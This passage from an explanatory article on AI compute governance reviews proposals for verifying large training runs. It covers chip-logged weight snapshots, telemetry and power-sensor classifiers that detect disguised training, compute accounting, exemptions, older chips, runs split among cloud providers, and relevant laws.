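| Chips sold without the needed features | Sensors and network taps outside the chip | Partly solved |
| Runs split among several owners | Workload checks by each cloud provider | Partly solved |
| Small additions of data | Fingerprints of every update | Solved in a limited setting |
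| Small edits to the weights | Exact repeats, gradient checks | Solved in a limited setting |
| Attacks that combine several methods | On a 2025 list of open problems | Open in 2025 |
| Verifiers who lack the prover's hardware | Arithmetic that gives the same result on different chips | Solved in a limited setting |

The six problems from memory to split ownership concern the chips and determine whether inspectors can get a useful snapshot.

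### Finding the weights in memory

During training, a chip's memory holds gradients, optimizer state and intermediate results as well as weights, and each developer's software arranges them differently. The logging firmware has to copy the region that holds the weights. If the chip's owner could choose the region, they could direct the firmware to harmless numbers instead.

Shavit suggested settling the question afterwards. The firmware would log the regions that the owner says contain the weights and a copy of the compiled program running on the chip. The verifier would later match that program to the owner's source code and work out where the program stores the weights. Changes to standard software such as PyTorch could make this analysis easier. If developers refuse to show their source code, the comparison would have to take place under the same protections as the transcript checks. A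 stricter option is for a server that the verifier trusts to approve and sign every program before a chip will run it, much as Apple does with iPhone apps.

The firmware could also copy the whole memory and leave the search for later. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so a year-long run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP on about 15,900 chips would produce about 46 petabytes of copies if the firmware took one snapshot per chip every ten days. The owner could delete the copies once inspectors had finished. However, inspectors couldn't identify the weights even in a full copy if the program stored them in scrambled form.

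The first challenge that Baker and colleagues (2025) list for security features built into chips is to identify the program and locate the model and data, even when the developer tries to obscure them. They assume that the verifier can trust the chip's system software. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) drops that assumption and measures signals such as computing speed and memory bandwidth without relying on the chip's security hardware. These signals may indicate what kind of work a chip is doing, but they don't locate the weights.

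### Telling training from other work

The chips that train large models are also used for scientific work, such as climate simulations, and for inference, which means running a finished model to get answers. Shavit saw no straightforward way for firmware to tell whether a job was training and therefore needed snapshots. He thought inference was the easiest exception to handle, because the firmware can also take a snapshot of a finished model, and the verifier can trace it to a transcript just as it would a snapshot from training. For scientific work, he suggested that the compiler for non-AI programs could sign its output.

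Researchers had already trained classifiers to recognize types of computing work. According to *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), a 2022 classifier reached 95 percent accuracy across ten model architectures, and others did about as well on different kinds of high-performance computing, some using only power draw. Cloud companies already collect some of the data these classifiers use, because they need it for billing. But *Governing Through the Cloud* cautions that these results may not carry over to frontier models in ordinary commercial use, and the tests did not focus on users who disguise their work.

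#### Readings from inside the chip

*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) tested ways of disguising training in detail. Nvidia's GPUs report nine quantities, including power draw, temperature, memory use and data traffic, and reading them once per second does not noticeably slow the chip. The readings contain no information about the weights or the training data. The researchers recorded 1,404 runs on nine GPU models, from a laptop chip to the B200, a recent data-center chip. They then trained a random forest, a set of decision trees that vote on the answer, to distinguish training from other workloads.

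The classifier was right 98.2 percent of the time. It generalized well to new hardware. When the researchers trained it on eight GPU models and tested it on a ninth, it was at least 99.4 percent accurate on undisguised work. Training it on a single consumer GPU gave much worse results, with accuracy often below 50 percent on data-center chips.

Over five rounds, the researchers invented 20 families of disguises and retrained the classifier after each round. It caught every disguise that it had seen in training. The harder test was to leave one family out of the training data and see whether the classifier recognized it anyway:

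| Type of disguise | Detection when unfamiliar |
|---|---|
| Varying the chip's workload | 59 to 100% |
| Using less memory or imitating other jobs | 80 to 100% |
| Mixing training with inference | 87 to 100% |
| Combinations on one GPU | 98 to 100% |
| Disguises spread over several GPUs | at least 99.6% |
| Disguises built with access to the classifier | 43 to 87% |

Rahman and Tajdari attribute these results partly to physics. A training step takes more computation than a forward pass, so it uses more energy. An evader can spread the extra energy use over time or train less, but can't avoid it. Training on several GPUs also produces characteristic traffic between them. This is encouraging for rules about large runs, although the largest machines in the tests had eight GPUs and frontier runs use many thousands.

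The classifier wrongly flagged 3.06 percent of the non-training recordings as training. If 100,000 chips were doing permitted work, that rate would produce about 3,000 false alarms at any one time. Watching for longer would remove some of them, but not those from permitted work that always resembles training. A regulator can reduce false alarms by requiring stronger evidence before it flags a chip, but it would then miss more disguised training runs.

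#### A sensor outside the chip

The operator's own software passes on the GPU's readings, so the scheme works only if the chip protects those readings against forgery. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) avoided this dependence by clamping a current sensor around the power cables of an Nvidia H200. They made 930 five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work, at ten million measurements per second. Their classifier separated training, inference and other work with 97 percent accuracy on models that were not in its training data.

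The weight update is the clearest sign of training. Its speed depends mainly on how fast the chip can move data through memory, so the chip draws less power than during the rest of the step. Most of the useful signal lay below 20,000 cycles per second, and keeping only one in 256 measurements barely affected the results. A practical sensor could therefore measure much less often than the one in the experiment.

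Gargiulo and Kulp also recorded training under four disguises and tested each one with a classifier that had seen only the other three. For three of the disguises, the classifier detected training at least 99 percent of the time. The fourth trained only a small set of weights between stretches of inference, and detection fell to between 48 and 88 percent. Adding a rule that looks for the brief drop in power during an update raised this to at least 98 percent. But the researchers wrote that rule with this disguise in mind, so the result doesn't show how well the method would handle a new one. All the recordings also came from a single H200.

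The disguises reduced training speed by 28 to 69 percent, so the same training would take 1.4 to 3.3 times as long. On chips that log snapshots, the longer run would also leave more of them.

#### How far classification helps

A classifier could tell inspectors which chips to check, but it can't replace snapshots, because it doesn't identify the model or the data. If it marked a fifth of an owner's chips as training, inspectors who sampled only those would need about a fifth as many inspections, but they would miss any run that the classifier missed. If the classifier has a 95 percent chance of recognizing a run, and sampling then has a 90 percent chance of finding it, the overall chance of detection is about 86 percent, so it would make sense to keep inspecting some of the other chips too.

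The boundary between training and inference is also becoming less useful for regulation. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites models that gain ability by computing for longer when they answer, as well as more powerful fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning adds a practical difficulty because an honest run mixes long stretches of inference with updates, much like the disguises in these experiments. A classifier may recognize the updates but miss the computation used to generate the answers.

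### Exempting chips and short runs

Shavit wanted to spare universities and small research groups the cost of keeping transcripts. He also expected that some chips would have to go unlogged until verifiers could reliably recognize non-AI work. The verifier's guarantee would therefore cover only the chips that owners agreed to have monitored, and governments would have to press owners to include more over time.

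Even a small share of exempt chips can add up to a lot of computing power. If a country had ten million H100s and exempted 1 percent of them, those 100,000 chips could perform 10^26 FLOP in less than 12 days at full speed. Shavit suggests limiting the connections between exempt chips, because large training runs rely on fast links. An H100 can exchange data with other chips at 900 gigabytes per second, compared with 64 for the RTX 4090, a consumer card. But inspectors would need a way to confirm afterwards how an owner had connected its chips, and Shavit left that problem to others.

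Slower links may also become less of an obstacle to large training runs. In *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance*, Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues (2024) cite substantial work on training across distant clusters and ask how efficiently developers could train with many small clusters. As such training becomes more efficient, limiting connections does less to prevent a large run on exempt chips.

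Baker and colleagues largely avoid the problem by verifying only very large computing use, defined as thousands of high-end chips running for several months. They suggest that the threshold could rise to hundreds of thousands of chips. Most universities would fall below either threshold and have nothing to prove. The definition counts scattered chips as one cluster if a single party controls them, so an owner can't avoid verification by spreading its chips over many buildings. But the verifier still has to find out who controls the chips, and small models trained for a dangerous purpose would go unverified.

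Monitored chips that did only a little training pose a related problem. Under Shavit's plan, the owner still needs a transcript for every small experiment that leaves a snapshot. Shavit hoped for a simpler proof that a chip had taken part only in a short run.

Workload records might help show that no large training run took place. If protected readings showed that a chip trained for one day and ran inference for the rest of the month, the chip could have contributed at most about 8.6 × 10^19 FLOP of training, assuming H100-class speed. Other chips could have continued the same run, so the verifier would have to add up the records of every chip that could have taken part. If the total fell below the legal threshold, no run above the threshold could have happened on those chips, and the owner might not need transcripts. The classifier experiments did not test this use, and a training run disguised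 as inference would make the total too low.

For owners with few chips, simple arithmetic may be enough to rule out a large training run. A thousand H100s can perform about 3.2 × 10^25 FLOP in a year, so they can't complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in that time on their own. An inspector would need to confirm the number of chips and check that the owner didn't share a run with other owners.

### Chips already in use

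By 2023, manufacturers had sold hundreds of thousands of AI chips, many without the security features that Shavit's proposal needed. He warned that governments might be unable to upgrade these chips or even find them. These chips and consumer hardware limit how small a training run the system can reliably detect. He expected the older chips to matter less as newer ones became faster.

If every new chip logged snapshots from now on and total capacity kept growing 2.5-fold per year, the chips sold before the change would make up 40 percent of capacity after one year and 6 percent after three. But those chips could still do as much computation as before. One percent of the 15 million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI counted in early 2026 could complete a training run the size of Grok 4's in about 39 days at full speed. Each year that new chips ship without logging therefore adds to the unmonitored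 capacity that inspectors will later have to deal with.

External equipment could make it possible to include older chips. Shavit suggested permanently attaching each one to an ordinary processor that has the necessary security features and could manage the logging. Baker and colleagues propose fitting existing data centers with sensors or with devices that intercept the data passing between chips. Gargiulo and Kulp's experiment supports the use of power sensors, since theirs needed no support from the GPU. The sensors did require physical access, and Gargiulo and Kulp expect that a regulator would probably have to monitor the equipment on site constantly.

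None of this helps with chips that inspectors can't find. Reuel and colleagues describe smuggling as straightforward and note that nobody can determine a chip's location or owner after export. One proposed solution measures how quickly a chip answers a trusted server. Since no signal travels faster than light, an answer within two milliseconds means the chip is at most 300 kilometres from the server. The chip needs an identity that others can't copy, or a different machine near the server could answer for it. Reuel and colleagues also mention a test that many chips could complete in time only if they were in the same place, which would reveal whether an owner had secretly sold some.

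### Runs split among several owners

Suppose a rule requires cloud companies to report training runs above 10^26 FLOP. A developer could split such a run among ten companies, so that each sees only about 10^25 FLOP. Rahman and Tajdari cite a 2025 argument by Seferis and Fist that regulators can detect this if every company can reliably recognize training on its own chips. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier is meant to provide that ability. Its results on disguised training spread over several GPUs are encouraging, although those GPUs were all in the same machine.

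Someone who recognizes the ten parts as training must also establish that they belong to the same run, which is difficult if the developer rents the chips under different names. Reuel and colleagues list two separate challenges: detecting work that customers divide among accounts or providers, and identifying attempts at decentralized training.

Weight snapshots have an advantage here because the verifier doesn't have to match up the parts itself. A snapshot from any one of the ten companies requires a transcript that explains the whole model, including computation done elsewhere. But inspectors still have to find a snapshot, which is harder when several owners share the run.

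A violator could also train a model using some hidden chips and some unreported time on declared ones. Baker and colleagues estimate a regime's strength from its weakest part, but acknowledge that this ignores small violations that add up.

### What became of snapshots in later agendas

Both later agendas keep logging as one option among several. Reuel and colleagues first consider trusted execution environments, protected areas of a chip that can run a program in isolation and sign a statement about what they ran. A chip could sign a hash of the program's inputs and outputs, and the owner could later prove what those inputs and outputs were without publishing them. If such environments are unavailable or impractical, the alternative is hashed weight snapshots, with transcripts and a neutral cluster.

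Signed statements from the chip about what it computed could remove much of the need to repeat training, but the verifier would have to trust the chip even more than under Shavit's plan. Reuel and colleagues note that existing hardware lacks the necessary firmware, which might have to be unusually secure. For the snapshot route, they repeat three difficulties that Shavit raised: randomness in training, building a cluster that both sides trust, and checking transcripts efficiently for the largest models.

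Reuel and colleagues also repeat the limits of Choi and colleagues' method, including that it was tested only on language models and against one attack at a time. They suggest developing an equivalent of proof-of-learning for large scientific jobs, so that a chip owner could show that the chips had run a climate simulation, for example.

Baker and colleagues rely on redundancy. They describe six layers of verification, each of which could in principle establish compliance without the others. Three depend on people: whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence services. The other three are technical:

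| Layer | How it works | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Features built into chips | Chips log traces of their work for confidential analysis | States may not trust the supplier, and insecure chips may need replacing |
| Network taps | Devices that both sides have vetted intercept data between chips and compare it with declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware next to the chip |
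| Sensors and repeated work | A trusted cluster repeats samples of declared work, and sensors estimate how much work the chips did in total | Needs new sensors, separate clusters and better tests for forgeries |

Logging chips fit in the first layer, built-in features, which Baker and colleagues think could eventually give the most precise results because they offer the fullest view of what a chip does. The case for the two external layers is that states could add them to existing hardware and design them for security from the start. A state that doesn't trust its rival's chipmaker could help vet a tap or sensor instead.

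The sensor layer uses a method called compute accounting. Suppose sensors indicate that a data center performed 10^25 FLOP in a month, and the owner declares jobs that add up to 9 × 10^24. The verifier repeats parts of these jobs to confirm they are genuine and took as much computation as the owner claims. The owner then has to explain the missing tenth. The method covers inference and scientific work as well as training, so the verifier doesn't have to classify a job before checking it.

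Accounting is better than snapshots at showing that most of a fleet's work was legitimate, but measurement error can conceal a single forbidden run. A fleet of a million H100s running at 40 percent of full speed performs about 1.3 × 10^28 FLOP in a year. A 5 percent error in that estimate could leave as much as 6 × 10^26 FLOP unexplained, which is more than Epoch AI estimates was used to train Grok 4. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that small uses could go undetected within the error. By Shavit's formula, inspectors could find a run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP in the same fleet with about 150 random inspections a year, if the chips logged snapshots.

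Accounting also depends on the repeat being a reliable test. Baker and colleagues list several open challenges, including detecting code and data designed to pass a partial repeat, the problem that defeated the first version of proof-of-learning. They also need better predictions of how much power a declared job should use. For network taps, the main challenge is to show from the intercepted traffic that a cluster did the declared work and nothing else.

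### Chips, laws and agreements

The clearest legal precedent for oversight of large training runs is Executive Order 14110 in the United States. From October 2023, it required developers to tell the federal government about runs above 10^26 FLOP and about their security and risk management. The government rescinded the order in January 2025, as Rahman and Tajdari recount. The order relied on developers' reports rather than on weight snapshots or transcripts that an inspector could check against the chips. Reuel and colleagues discuss Article 55 of the European Union's AI Act, which requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, including with adversarial tests. Such tests examine how a model behaves but do not verify the developer's account of its training.

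Some of the necessary hardware already exists. Shavit noted that Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and AMD had agreed to adopt Caliptra, an open design for the component that checks a chip's firmware when it starts. According to Baker and colleagues, some versions of the security features their proposal needs are already common because they protect customers against hackers. These features can confirm which firmware a chip is running, but somebody still has to write firmware that logs the right information and persuade chipmakers to require it.

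In July 2025, Baker and colleagues still listed pilot programs, attempts to break the proposals, and the adoption of suitable security designs in leading chips as future work. They wrote that many of the technologies did not exist yet or had not been seriously tested. Work from 2026 describes particular components as similarly unfinished. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* places FlexHEG, a proposed family of secure devices for supervising AI chips, at an early design stage. Rahman and Tajdari conclude that the next question for their classifier is whether engineers can build hardware that protects the readings it uses. Gargiulo and Kulp write that even an external power sensor would need its own regulation and protection against tampering before a verifier could rely on it.
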